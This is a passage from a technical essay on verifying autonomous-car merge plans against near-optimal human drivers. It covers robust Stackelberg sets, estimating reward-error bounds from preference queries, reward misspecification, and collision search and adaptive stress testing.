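Choosing a plan that withstands every near-optimal response is harder than checking one. In a small linear example from Besançon and colleagues, the lowest objective value the leader can guarantee rises from 0 if the follower optimises exactly to 0.5 if the follower may fall short by 0.1. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) defines the follower's set by the same strict inequality, with its δ in place of 2δ here. It studies games with finitely many actions, in which the leader may randomise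 and picks the best strategy against the worst response in the set. Finding such a strategy to high accuracy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for all large games. The paper also proves that, apart from degenerate games, the leader's payoff approaches its ordinary value smoothly as the tolerance shrinks to zero. That result is reassuring for a robot that takes the tolerance into account when it plans, but it doesn't help one that has already committed to a merge, whose worst outcome can change from a completed lane change to a crash as δ passes δ*.

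### The spike in the constructed reward

The second half of the proof relies on a constructed reward function, which can give the driver odd preferences. With only three actions, the function is plausible, since a driver in a hurry might well value accelerating more than the model estimates. With continuous steering and acceleration, the function gives the driver a bonus for one exact sequence of actions, and she loses all of it if she turns the wheel a hundredth of a degree further. Such unlikely preferences cause the false alarms mentioned earlier.

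A verdict of safety still holds, because if no response in the near-optimal set leads to failure, none in any subset of it does. Gan and colleagues anticipate the related concern that a set which ignores why the follower deviates will be more conservative than one built around a particular cause. They respond with the smooth convergence just described, but this doesn't rule out false alarms for a fixed merge.

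One way to exclude spikes is to limit how quickly the error can change. Suppose that the errors for two action sequences a distance d apart can differ by at most L·d, for some constant L, as well as by at most 2δ. If u_H is the driver's best response, then for every alternative u,

R_H(u) − R_H(u_H) ≤ min(2δ, L·‖u − u_H‖).

The converse also holds, because an error that equals δ at u_H and declines at rate L in every direction, down to −δ, makes u_H optimal. The new condition excludes any response whose learned reward the driver could greatly increase with a small change. With δ = 0.15 and L = 1, for instance, it excludes a colliding response if another response only 0.1 away has a learned reward 0.20 higher. The plain theorem would keep that colliding response as long as its total shortfall from the best was less than 0.30. However, the new condition requires comparing u_H with every alternative,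 not just the predicted response.

### What happens when only the weights can change

Limiting the change to the feature weights also removes the spikes, but it usually excludes many near-optimal responses too. Over ten steps the driver chooses 20 numbers, and the near-optimal set normally fills a region of that 20-dimensional space. The lane-change model has only five weights, and multiplying them all by the same positive factor doesn't change her best response. So where her best response is unique and varies smoothly with the weights, the responses that are optimal for some choice of weights form a surface of at most four dimensions.

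The three-action example shows the same effect on a small scale. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of two features, clearance and progress, each with weight 1.

| Response | Clearance | Progress | R_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Hold speed | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Accelerate | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A driver who holds her speed instead of yielding gains 0.20 of progress and loses 0.35 of clearance, so she prefers holding only if her weight on progress is more than 1.75 times her weight on clearance. She prefers holding to accelerating only if that ratio is below 1.5. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so no driver of this kind ever holds her speed. She yields when the ratio is below 1.6 and accelerates when it is above that. Holding speed still enters the near-optimal set at δ = 0.075. If holding speed were the response that caused a collision, the merge's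 threshold under the theorem would be 0.075, even though no positive weights would lead a driver to choose that response.

The example also shows why the single inequality fails for weights. In the proof of Theorem 1, the constructed function subtracts the same amount from every rival of u_H. The rivals keep their order, û_H remains the strongest of them, and once u_H beats û_H it beats them all. A change of weights reorders the rivals. The extra weight on progress that would lift holding speed above yielding lifts accelerating even more. The condition on u_H becomes

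there are weights w′ within ε of w such that w′ · Φ(u_H) ≥ w′ · Φ(u) for every u,

with Φ again the sum of the features over the horizon. The driver's optimisation is back inside the verifier's.

An engineer who wants to keep one inequality can use a looser one. If u_H is optimal for some weights within ε of w, it must at least beat û_H under those weights, which gives

R_H* − R_H(u_H) ≤ ε · ‖Φ(û_H) − Φ(u_H)‖.

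This condition is necessary but not sufficient. It never excludes a driver who belongs in the set, so a proof of safety based on it is valid. In the example, it gives the exact threshold for accelerating, ε ≈ 0.32. It also admits holding speed once ε reaches about 0.37, which is another false alarm.

Theoretical evidence suggests that no general shortcut exists for weights. Buchheim and Henke (2019), in *The bilevel continuous knapsack problem with uncertain follower's objective*, study a leader who sets the capacity of a knapsack and a follower who fills it with the items, or fractions of items, that are worth most to him. The follower's total value is a weighted sum, like the driver's reward. They treat an uncertain objective and a follower who may choose suboptimally as closely related models, and Theorem 1 makes the two coincide for its own broad set of rewards. However, when the item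 values can lie anywhere in an ellipsoid, even computing the worst case for a fixed capacity is NP-hard. Limiting the weights to a ball around w has the same form.

The hardness concerns problems with many items, whereas the lane change has only five weights. A program could cover the allowed weights with a fine grid and solve the driver's problem at each point, though the result would depend on the spacing. Checking only the most extreme weights is not enough, because a driver whose weights lie between those of two tested drivers may choose a response that neither of them chose. In ordinary robust optimisation an engineer can often test only the corners of the uncertainty set, but Buchheim and Henke show that this fails when the outcome also depends on a follower's own optimisation.

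Theorem 1 does not assume shared features, though that assumption can also make verification easier. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) deals with the reverse problem of testing whether a robot's values match a person's. It proves that an efficient exact test exists if the robot plans optimally and both rewards are linear in the same features. The test can use either the robot's reward weights or its preferences between trajectories.

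The half-gap formula also requires that the reward of each trajectory can err independently of the others, which a weighted sum doesn't allow. *Smoothed analysis of stability radii for the assignment problem* (2026) treats a case where errors are shared. The assignment problem matches, say, n workers to n jobs at the lowest total cost, and the errors affect the cost of each pairing. The stability radius then lies between 1/(2n) and 1/4 of the gap between the best and second-best assignments. The half-gap formula doesn't hold here because two assignments can share pairings, and errors in those cancel. The same happens in driving if engineers bound the reward error at each time step by e. When a colliding trajectory departs from the predicted one only in the last k steps, the errors in the earlier steps cancel, and reversing the order of the two requires e to be at least the gap divided by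 2k.

### Bounding differences instead of values

Theorem 1 also holds under the weaker assumption described earlier, that the error in the difference between any two trajectories' rewards is at most 2δ. The forward half of the proof becomes shorter. Let A be the predicted trajectory and B the one the driver chooses. She likes B at least as much as A, so R_H†(A) − R_H†(B) is zero or negative, while the learned difference R_H(A) − R_H(B) is the shortfall g. The error in this difference is therefore at least g, so g ≤ 2δ. The spiked function still works for the backward half, because it changes the difference between u_H and any other sequence by at most 2δ and doesn't change any other difference.

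The weaker assumption holds exactly when R_H† lies within δ of R_H after subtracting some constant. If the errors on all trajectories fit in a band of width 2δ, subtracting the middle of the band leaves no error larger than δ. The weaker assumption is also closer to what an engineer can measure, because a person's preference between two trajectories gives information about the difference between their rewards, not about either reward alone.

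The forward half uses the bound for only one pair, the predicted trajectory and the one the driver chooses. To show that a plan is safe, it is therefore enough to bound the error in comparisons between the predicted trajectory and those that lead to failure. In the three-action example, the driver will not accelerate as long as the model overstates the advantage of yielding over accelerating by less than 0.30, however wrong it is about holding speed.

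## Estimating how wrong the learned reward may be

Theorem 1 takes δ as given, so an engineer still has to find a value for it. Sadigh and colleagues estimate it by asking people which of two trajectories they prefer.

### What one answer reveals

Let Δ(ξ) = R_H†(ξ) − R_H(ξ) be the error on a trajectory ξ, and let χ = Δ(A) − Δ(B) be the difference between the errors on two trajectories. A person watches A and B and says which she prefers. If she prefers A, then R_H†(A) > R_H†(B), and writing R_H + Δ for R_H† on both sides gives

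χ > R_H(B) − R_H(A).

The right-hand side contains only learned rewards, so a program can compute it before she answers. Call it the cut point, τ. If she prefers A, χ lies above τ, and if she prefers B, it lies below. (One equation in the paper defines the error with the opposite sign. This makes no difference as long as positive and negative values of χ are equally likely.)

Suppose A shows her yielding to a merging car, with a learned reward of 1.00, and B shows her holding her speed, with a learned reward of 0.85. The cut point is −0.15. If she prefers B, the model has overstated the advantage of yielding by more than 0.15. If she prefers A, as the model predicts, χ could be anything above −0.15, so the model may be exactly right or may greatly understate how much she likes to yield. Her answer shows only which side of the cut point χ is on, not how far away it is, so an engineer who wants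 to detect errors of 0.5 has to ask about pairs whose learned rewards differ by about that much.

The questions don't require the true reward to have any particular form. The driver with the loose load will prefer trajectories without hard braking, so her answers will reveal an error that changing the feature weights couldn't correct.

### Fitting a distribution to the answers

After M questions, the program sorts the cut points from lowest to highest and estimates p_i, the probability that χ is below the cut point τ_i. These probabilities can't fall as the cut points rise. Among all the sequences that obey this rule, the program picks the one that makes the recorded answers most probable. With "+" for an answer that puts χ above the cut point and "−" for one that puts it below, that sequence maximises

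Σ₊ log(1 − p_i) + Σ₋ log p_i.

Without the ordering rule, the best fit would be p_i = 0 at every + and p_i = 1 at every −. These values usually zigzag, so the rule forces some neighbouring answers to share a value. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best shared value for a group is the proportion of − answers in it.

Sadigh and colleagues find where each group begins and ends by drawing a path on squared paper. They move one square to the right for each + in the sorted answers and one square up for each −. A string pulled tight underneath the path, from start to end, forms the lower edge of the path's convex hull, and each straight piece is one group. If the path dipped below a straight piece, the answers before the dip would contain a smaller proportion of − than those after it. Lowering the probabilities before the dip and raising those after it would then improve the fit without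 breaking the ordering rule.

Take ten answers, + + − + + − − + − −, at cut points from −0.45 to 0.45 in steps of 0.1. The path's string touches it at (0, 0), (2, 0), (4, 1), (5, 3) and (5, 5), which gives four groups:

| Cut points | Answers | Proportion of − | Fitted probability that χ is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45, −0.35 | + + | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| −0.25, −0.15, −0.05 | − + + | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
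| 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 | − − + | 2 of 3 | 2/3 |
| 0.35, 0.45 | − − | 2 of 2 | 1 |

Sorting takes O(M log M) time and the rest is linear in M, so collecting the answers takes far longer than processing them.

In the last step, the engineer chooses 2δ so that |χ| exceeds it with probability below ε. Here ε is the tolerated share of errors, whereas earlier it was the distance between two sets of weights. The engineer needs only the distribution of χ, not that of Δ, because Theorem 1 also holds when the bound applies to differences.

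### What ten answers leave open

In the example, the fitted probability that χ lies below −0.35 is 0, and the fitted probability that it lies below 0.35 is 1. Ten answers therefore appear to prove that |χ| never exceeds 0.35, which would make δ = 0.175 safe for arbitrarily small ε.

For positive errors, the claim depends on two answers, at 0.35 and 0.45. If χ exceeded 0.45 in 30% of comparisons, the person could still give both answers about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). Changing only the last answer from − to + would merge the last five answers into a single group with a fitted probability of 3/5. The estimated chance of an error above 0.45 would then be 40%, with no upper limit on the error's size.

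Bounding the rate of rare errors takes many more questions. Suppose an engineer wants 95% confidence that χ exceeds some cut point in at most 1% of comparisons. If she asks every question at that cut point, she needs 299 answers, all of them −, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A hundred − answers would only lower the limit to about 3%. The fitted curve doesn't reflect this difference, since it reaches 1 after a final run of − answers whether the run contains two answers or two hundred.

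Statisticians call such records current status data. A single medical examination, for example, can show that a disease has begun by a certain date but not when it began, and *Divide and Conquer in Non-standard Problems and the Super-efficiency Phenomenon* (2016) notes that the model has many uses in epidemiology. *Maximum smoothed likelihood estimation and smoothed maximum likelihood estimation* (2010) explains that, under mild smoothness conditions, the error of the maximum-likelihood curve at any fixed point shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of observations. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times for an ordinary average. *Uniform convergence rate of nonparametric maximum likelihood estimator* (Malov, 2019) gives conditions under which the largest error over a finite interval shrinks almost as fast, in proportion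 to (log n / n)^(1/3). Without the unknown constant, this expression equals 0.36 for 100 answers and 0.05 for 100,000.

Confidence intervals for the curve are also difficult to construct. The usual formula requires the density of χ at each point where an interval is computed, one of the complications noted in *The nonparametric bootstrap for the current status model* (2017). When the cut points are evenly spaced, as in the example, *Likelihood based inference for current status data on a grid* (2012) shows that the correct formula also depends on how the spacing compares with the number of observations.

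Sadigh and colleagues mention fitting a normal distribution instead. This needs fewer answers, but the estimated tails then depend on the assumed shape. Suppose χ has a standard deviation of 0.1 in 95% of comparisons and 1.0 in the other 5%, perhaps because the model lacks a feature that only sometimes matters. Errors larger than 1 in magnitude occur in about 1.6% of comparisons. A normal distribution with the same overall standard deviation would predict them in about 0.004%.

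### The reported value of δ

Sadigh and colleagues asked a person 100 questions and chose δ = 0.1 "for confidence level of ε = 0.74". They define ε as the tolerated error and 1 − ε as the confidence level, so, taken literally, the confidence is 26% and |χ| may exceed 0.2 in up to 74% of comparisons. If 0.74 is instead the confidence level, |χ| may exceed 0.2 in up to 26% of comparisons. The second reading is more plausible, because few engineers would choose a bound that they expect to fail three times out of four, but Sadigh and colleagues don't specify which they meant.

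Either way, the bound is far from what a safety case needs. If χ is normally distributed around zero and the stated probabilities are exact, the figures imply the following values:

| | 74% confidence | 26% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of χ | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| δ that covers 95% of comparisons | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| δ that covers 99% of comparisons | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The lane change passes at δ = 0.1 because its violation threshold is 0.11, but it would fail at every δ in this table. The verdict on the merge therefore depends heavily on an ε that would be too high to accept as a failure rate, although a comparison in which |χ| exceeds 2δ is not itself a collision.

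Sadigh and colleagues say the method provides statistical verification guarantees. Such a guarantee needs both the share of comparisons that may exceed the bound and the confidence that this share is right after only 100 answers, but the paper gives at most the share. Conformal prediction can set a margin from held-out data without estimating the whole distribution.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

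The method assumes that the errors on the two trajectories are independent draws from one distribution. Similar trajectories probably have similar errors, because a feature missing from the model affects both. If the errors on A and B have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of χ is less than a third of its value when the errors are independent. An engineer who asks only about small variations on one manoeuvre may therefore find a small δ and apply it to a comparison between braking and crashing, where the errors have much less in common.

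The size of χ must also be independent of the cut point, and it may not be. For example, the driver whose true reward is exactly twice the learned one agrees with the model on every question. Her answers therefore switch from + to − at zero, and the fit gives almost no error, even though |χ| always equals the difference between the two learned rewards. That error is harmless, but it shows that we can infer the size of an error from preferences only by assuming this independence.

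Symmetry matters less. The answers depend only on differences between errors, which don't show whether the distribution of Δ is symmetric, so Sadigh and colleagues assume that it is when they recover Δ from χ. An engineer who takes 2δ directly from the distribution of χ can skip that step.

People must also give consistent answers and always have a preference. A careless answer at an extreme cut point can inflate δ, as the changed answer in the example did, but this errs on the side of caution. Leaving out questions that a person can't decide is more dangerous because it can discard evidence of a large error. For example, if she sees no difference between two trajectories whose learned rewards differ by 0.35, her true rewards for them are about equal, so the error |χ| is about 0.35.

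Finally, the answers have to match how people drive. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that a person's stated preferences may differ from the reward she would optimise in practice, but consider them a reasonable estimate for finding failures. This is hard to accept without a test. Someone watching two clips at a desk may well prefer the one in which she lets the other car in, but close the gap when she is late for work. This kind of error would make every answer look reassuring.

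### From sampled pairs to the chosen trajectory

Even a perfect estimate of the distribution of χ would not be enough to establish the bound that Theorem 1 requires. The bound must hold for the predicted trajectory and the one the driver chooses. A quantile of χ describes a pair drawn at random, but these two trajectories result from choices that depend on the model's errors. The planner tends to pick plans for which R_H overstates the driver's willingness to make room. The driver then picks the response with the highest true reward, R_H + Δ, which favours responses whose reward R_H underestimates.

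The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose she has 100 responses with equal learned rewards, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error averages zero for a response picked at random, but about 0.25 for the one she chooses. With 10,000 responses, the average error for her choice rises to about 0.39. Real trajectories overlap, so there are fewer effectively independent options than action sequences, but nobody has counted the independent options for the lane change.

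Bakshi and Bose (2026), in their preprint *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured a similar effect in a related setting. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Their robot uses the learned reward as its own objective, whereas the merging car uses R_H to predict someone else's behaviour, but both planners search for plans that score well under a reward learned from limited human data.

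Bakshi and Bose's planner starts from a cloned policy, a controller trained to imitate earlier behaviour. At each step it generates 256 random variations of the policy's plan, simulates each for 20 steps and scores the result with a small neural network trained on people's preferences or on synthetic ones. It then executes the first action of a weighted average of the plans. A temperature setting determines how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. Bakshi and Bose call a temperature of 3 gentle search and 0.01 hard search. The planner used the simulator's true physics, so errors in predicting motion could not explain the results. For comparison, they also ran the planner with the true reward in place of the learned network.

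The tasks were two simulated walkers, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and a robot arm that had to open a drawer or slide a plate. The figures are averages of the true reward:

| Task and training labels | Cloned policy | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 from a crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 from a crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
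| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 from one person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Harder search made the robot do worse by the true reward in all five cases. On Hopper, even the perfect scorer did worse than the cloned policy, because the walker fell over in ways that a 20-step plan is too short to capture, so only part of the loss on Hopper is due to learning. Search helped on a further task, opening a window, where it raised the true reward from 295 to between 375 and 392. With 2,000 synthetic labels, search also became safe on the drawer, but not on the plate.

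The drawer experiment with human labels matters most for estimating δ. One author compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which had the higher true reward. He or she couldn't tell 55 pairs apart, but matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest. The resulting scorer was 97% accurate on held-out comparisons, the best in the study. Yet with hard search, the robot opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in 10 of 10. Further tests suggested that the 55 undecided pairs were the reason. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the decided pairs, also in their true order, it never did. The planner therefore needs accurate labels for close comparisons, which are the ones people are least able to judge.

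Accuracy on ordinary comparisons also failed to predict how well a scorer ranked the planner's proposals. The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true rewards. The Hopper scorer's correlation with true reward was 0.08 across individual steps in the recorded data and 0.66 across the proposals.

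Bakshi and Bose also prove how large the gap can be. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across N proposals. If the planner picks the plan with the highest score, its true advantage over the average plan can fall short of its predicted advantage by as much as σ√(N − 1), and no smaller bound holds for every pattern of errors. For N = 256 this is about 16σ. The bound doesn't depend on who chooses, so it also applies to a driver choosing among N responses. If σ is 0.05 and N is 256, the error on the response she picks could be 0.8, but only if nearly all of the error is concentrated there.

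The safest remedy they tested was to check the scorer on the planner's own proposals. They ranked 100 pairs of proposals by true reward and used the scorer's agreement with that ranking to limit how hard the planner searched. On the drawer and the plate, the robot then succeeded in every run and kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's reward. A deployed robot has no access to the true reward, so people would have to rank the pairs, and they can't detect mistakes they share with the scorer. When the person who had labelled the drawer data also ranked the proposals, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 when the other author ranked them.

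These results all come from simulations with small networks, and most are based on 10 runs, so they don't show how large the effect would be for a merging car. But they suggest asking people different questions when estimating δ. In the drawer task, replacing half of 500 labels with labels on the planner's own trajectories raised the average reward under hard search from 504 to 834. The safety half of Theorem 1 needs only comparisons between the predicted trajectory and those that lead to failure, so an engineer could first search for failing responses and then ask people to compare them with the predicted trajectory, ideally people other than those whose driving produced R_H.

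### Deriving δ from the fit

Deriving δ from the fitting procedure itself would take less work. The weights in R_H come from assuming that drivers are noisily rational, and if that assumption is nearly true, the weights might be nearly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the model of behaviour guarantees that the error in the inferred reward is also small.

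Their first result is negative. They compare the assumed behaviour with the real behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. For any problem with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any positive limit on this divergence, there is a possible human who stays within the limit in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. This human is much more likely than assumed to take exactly the actions in the data, and otherwise behaves almost as assumed. The divergence stays small because each of those actions occupies a tiny interval, but the error is large because the reward is fitted only to those actions. This construction resembles the spiked reward function in the proof of Theorem 1 and is about as unlikely to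 describe a real driver.

Their second result excludes such spikes by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ, with curvature at least c. On average over data sets,

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where θ̃ is the inferred value, θ* the true one and D the average divergence in the situations that the person encounters. For c = 1 and D = 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2 in the weights. The bound is linear in the squared error, so halving the error in the weights takes a model with a quarter of the divergence.

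A bound on the weights also limits the error in the rewards, but this bound still wouldn't give a δ, because it holds on average over data sets and covers only true rewards that the parameters can express. It also requires D, which depends on how the person really behaves and what she wants. Hong and colleagues bound D for particular biases, such as misjudging how the world responds to one's actions. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their bound is 1,000 times the largest error in the person's beliefs about what will happen next, measured as a total difference in probability. An error of 0.01 would permit a divergence of 10, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

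The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the reward error fell steadily as the assumed model approached the simulated human. The same happened when a policy trained to imitate 10 real players replaced the simulated human. In each experiment, however, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, whereas the lane-change model has five weights that can trade off against one another.

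Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to three parts of this analysis. It assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. Its concavity condition is hard to interpret. Its distance between two rewards is also a poor guide to whether they lead to the same behaviour. For example, a reward and its negative are close together if both are small, yet they rank all behaviour in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. They conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is a later treatment of the same problems.

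The third objection is weaker against δ, because the violation threshold is a gap in the same learned reward and shrinks along with it. The distance that Skalse and Abate prefer would not be a good substitute, because it ignores the scale of the rewards, on which δ depends, and treats some rewards as equivalent that a short-horizon planner would not. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step preserves the ranking of policies, where s and s′ are successive states, γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Over N steps, the discounted additions sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_0). In the long run the first term vanishes, leaving a constant. But over the few steps that a merging car looks ahead, the first term depends on where the cars end up and can change the predicted response. A reward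 that explains a driver's long-run behaviour perfectly may therefore mispredict what she does in the next second.

Good predictions don't imply a correct reward either. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts her actions 99% of the time. A model that describes her motives better but gets a few details wrong may score lower, so a method that selects models only by their predictions may choose the wrong explanation. Driving data have the same weakness, because most of a journey involves no merging cars and so provides little evidence of how a driver would respond to one.

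The fit can also go wrong if the model has the wrong choice set, meaning the set of behaviours open to the person. Suppose a van hides a merging car until the last second, so a driver brakes late. A model that assumes she could have braked earlier will infer that she cares little about keeping clear of other cars. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, study such errors. In their example, a user steers a robot arm with a joystick and can't avoid spilling at least 75% of a cup of coffee. A robot that assumes she could have kept the cup upright concludes that she wanted to spill it. They prove that, if the user is perfectly rational, overestimating her choice set can make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while underestimating it can, at worst, teach the robot nothing. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some kinds of choice-set error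 neither help nor harm on average.

For verification, learning nothing is the much less harmful failure, because the engineer can see that the uncertainty is large and choose a large δ. Preference questions largely avoid the problem, because the person chooses between only two trajectories and the engineer knows both. This is a good reason to estimate δ from separate questions, as Sadigh and colleagues do, instead of from how well R_H fits the demonstrations used to learn it.

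## Searching for a collision and acting on the result

Theorem 1 reduces the search for a dangerous driver to finding the near-optimal response that gives the robot the lowest reward. Sadigh and colleagues solved this problem for two simulated encounters between a robot car and a human-driven car.

### Two simulated encounters

In the first encounter the robot changes into the human's lane, and in the second it crosses an intersection that she is also approaching. Both cars follow the point-mass model. The solver, a standard constrained optimisation package called Ipopt, took an average of 0.25 seconds per search on a 2.3 GHz processor.

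| | Lane change | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Driver follows R_H exactly | No collision | No collision |
| Riskier or closer pass, no collision | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.015 |
| Violation threshold | δ = 0.11 | δ = 0.025 |
| Collision shown | δ = 0.15 | δ = 0.05 |
| Verdict at the estimated δ = 0.1 | Passes narrowly | Fails |

Even if the estimate from the preference questions were exact, the failure at the intersection would be more reliable than the pass for the lane change. The failure is certain within the simulation, because the colliding response found at δ = 0.05 is also allowed at δ = 0.1, and anyone can replay it. The lane change passes only because the solver found no collision. If the solver overlooked a colliding response with a learned reward 0.19 below the best, the true threshold is 0.095, which is below 0.1, and the lane change fails too.

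### How probable the failing responses are

A threshold of 0.11 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward, but the noisily rational model with β = 1 converts it into a relative probability. The ratio of the failing response's probability density to that of the best response is exp(−2δ*), which is exp(−0.22), or about 0.80, for the lane change and exp(−0.05), or about 0.95, for the intersection. Under this model, the driver is almost as likely to follow one particular path into a collision as the particular path the robot predicted.

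This result is calculated from the published thresholds, not taken from the 2019 experiments. It holds only if the search used R_H at its fitted scale, and Sadigh and colleagues do not say whether it did. If they had divided the fitted weights by 10 before planning, the ratios would be about 0.11 and 0.61.

The ratios also don't give the chance of a crash. Steering and acceleration are continuous, so that chance also depends on what share of the possible action sequences ends in a collision. A dangerous path with 80% of the peak density adds little to that chance if every path slightly to either side of it is safe.

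Under the quadratic approximation that Levine and Koltun's method uses to fit the weights, the average shortfall of a noisily rational driver's response is half the number of action variables. Over a single time step she chooses two numbers, so the average shortfall is 1, and only about 20% of her responses come within 0.22 of the best. Over ten steps she chooses 20 numbers, the average shortfall is 10, and fewer than one response in a trillion comes that close. Most of the others may be harmless wobbles of the steering wheel, but the search doesn't examine them. So if the reward keeps its fitted scale, a merge that passes at δ = 0.1 is safe with a driver who pursues slightly different aims almost perfectly, but it may not be safe with one who has the predicted aims and pursues them as imprecisely as the fitted model assumes.

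### What the solver can miss

Ipopt starts from one candidate response and improves it by following slopes. It stops when no small change helps, even if a much worse collision lies elsewhere. In the intersection case, the curve of the robot's reward against δ has bumps, which Sadigh and colleagues suspect appeared because the solver got stuck in local optima.

An engineer can partly check this suspicion by looking for places where the curve rises. Raising δ only adds responses to the near-optimal set, so the lowest reward in the set cannot increase. If the curve rises, the solver has missed a response at least as bad as one it had already found at a smaller δ. Starting each search from the worst response found so far removes these rises, but it doesn't help the solver find collisions it has never come near.

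The engineer can make collisions easier to find by restarting the solver from many random starting points and keeping the worst result. If 1% of starting points lead to a collision, 100 restarts will miss it 37% of the time and 300 restarts about 5% of the time. At 0.25 seconds each, 300 restarts take 75 seconds. However, the engineer doesn't know the percentage. If only one starting point in a million leads to the collision, 300 restarts will almost certainly miss it, and the output will look the same as for a safe plan.

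It can help to start the search from an obvious collision, such as the driver accelerating into the robot, rather than near the predicted response. The program then raises the driver's learned reward while keeping the collision. By the half-gap formula, each collision found this way gives an upper limit on the violation threshold. Further searching can reduce this upper limit but can't establish a lower limit.

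A lower limit requires a method that covers every response, such as branch and bound. The program divides the possible action sequences into boxes and calculates an upper bound on the learned reward of any colliding response in each box. If that bound is at or below R_H* − 2δ, the program discards the box. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part. Once no boxes remain, this proves that no near-optimal response leads to a collision.

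The search is difficult because there can be so many boxes. Halving the range of each of 20 action variables once gives about a million boxes, and halving them again gives about a trillion. Discarding large boxes early reduces the work, but this is harder when the margin is narrow, because the ceilings must be accurate enough to separate two nearby values. If the program stops early, it still gives a range for the threshold. A range of 0.06 to 0.11 would show that an estimated δ of 0.05 is below the threshold, but not whether 0.1 is.

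### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure instead of the worst one within a fixed bound. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, argues that because traffic is complex and partly random, designers of autonomous cars can't eliminate every failure and so need to know which are most likely. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The program controls everything random in a simulation and gets a higher reward for causing a failure through more probable events. The method treats the simulator as a black box, so it also works for a planner whose internal calculations the tester can't inspect. Lee used it to find likely near-collisions between aircraft using a prototype collision-avoidance system.

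Under the noisily rational model of the driver, this search finds the same colliding response that determines δ* in the half-gap formula, because the most probable colliding response is the one with the highest learned reward.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) uses a much simpler model of people. A simulated car approaches a crosswalk at up to 25 miles per hour while one or two pedestrians cross. The car stops for people in the road but ignores anyone who hasn't stepped into it yet. The search controls the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensors. Koren and colleagues compared two search methods, one that builds a tree of possible futures and one that trains a neural network. Both found collisions, many of which happened because the car ignored people at the kerb. The collisions found by the neural network were more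 probable and took fewer simulation steps to find.

The pedestrians' accelerations follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so on average they keep the same speed and direction whatever the car does. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic distribution might depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention. This dependence is essential for testing an interaction-aware planner, because a merge relies on the prediction that the driver is more likely to brake if the robot merges. A model in which people don't respond to the robot can't represent that prediction.

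The scoring rule can also distort the ranking of failures. Each step adds a penalty of log(1 + M), where M measures how unusual the action is, roughly in standard deviations. Ten actions with M = 1 receive a total penalty of 6.9, while a single action with M = 10 receives only 2.4, so the rule ranks one violent movement above a gentle drift. The normal distribution gives the opposite order, because the ten small deviations lower the log-probability by 5 and the single large one by 50. The collision with the best score may therefore be far from the most probable one.

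Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method also tends to find collisions that the car could not have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a larger and more varied set of failures. For the lane change, an engineer can test whether the robot was at fault by repeating the driver's actions with the robot waiting instead of merging. If the cars still collide, the decision to merge did not cause the collision.

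### Adversarial drivers who still resemble people

All of these searches depend on how the simulated people behave. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular simulators usually move other vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recorded trajectories. A replayed driver follows the same path whether or not the robot merges, so a simulator that uses one can't test a merge that depends on her response.

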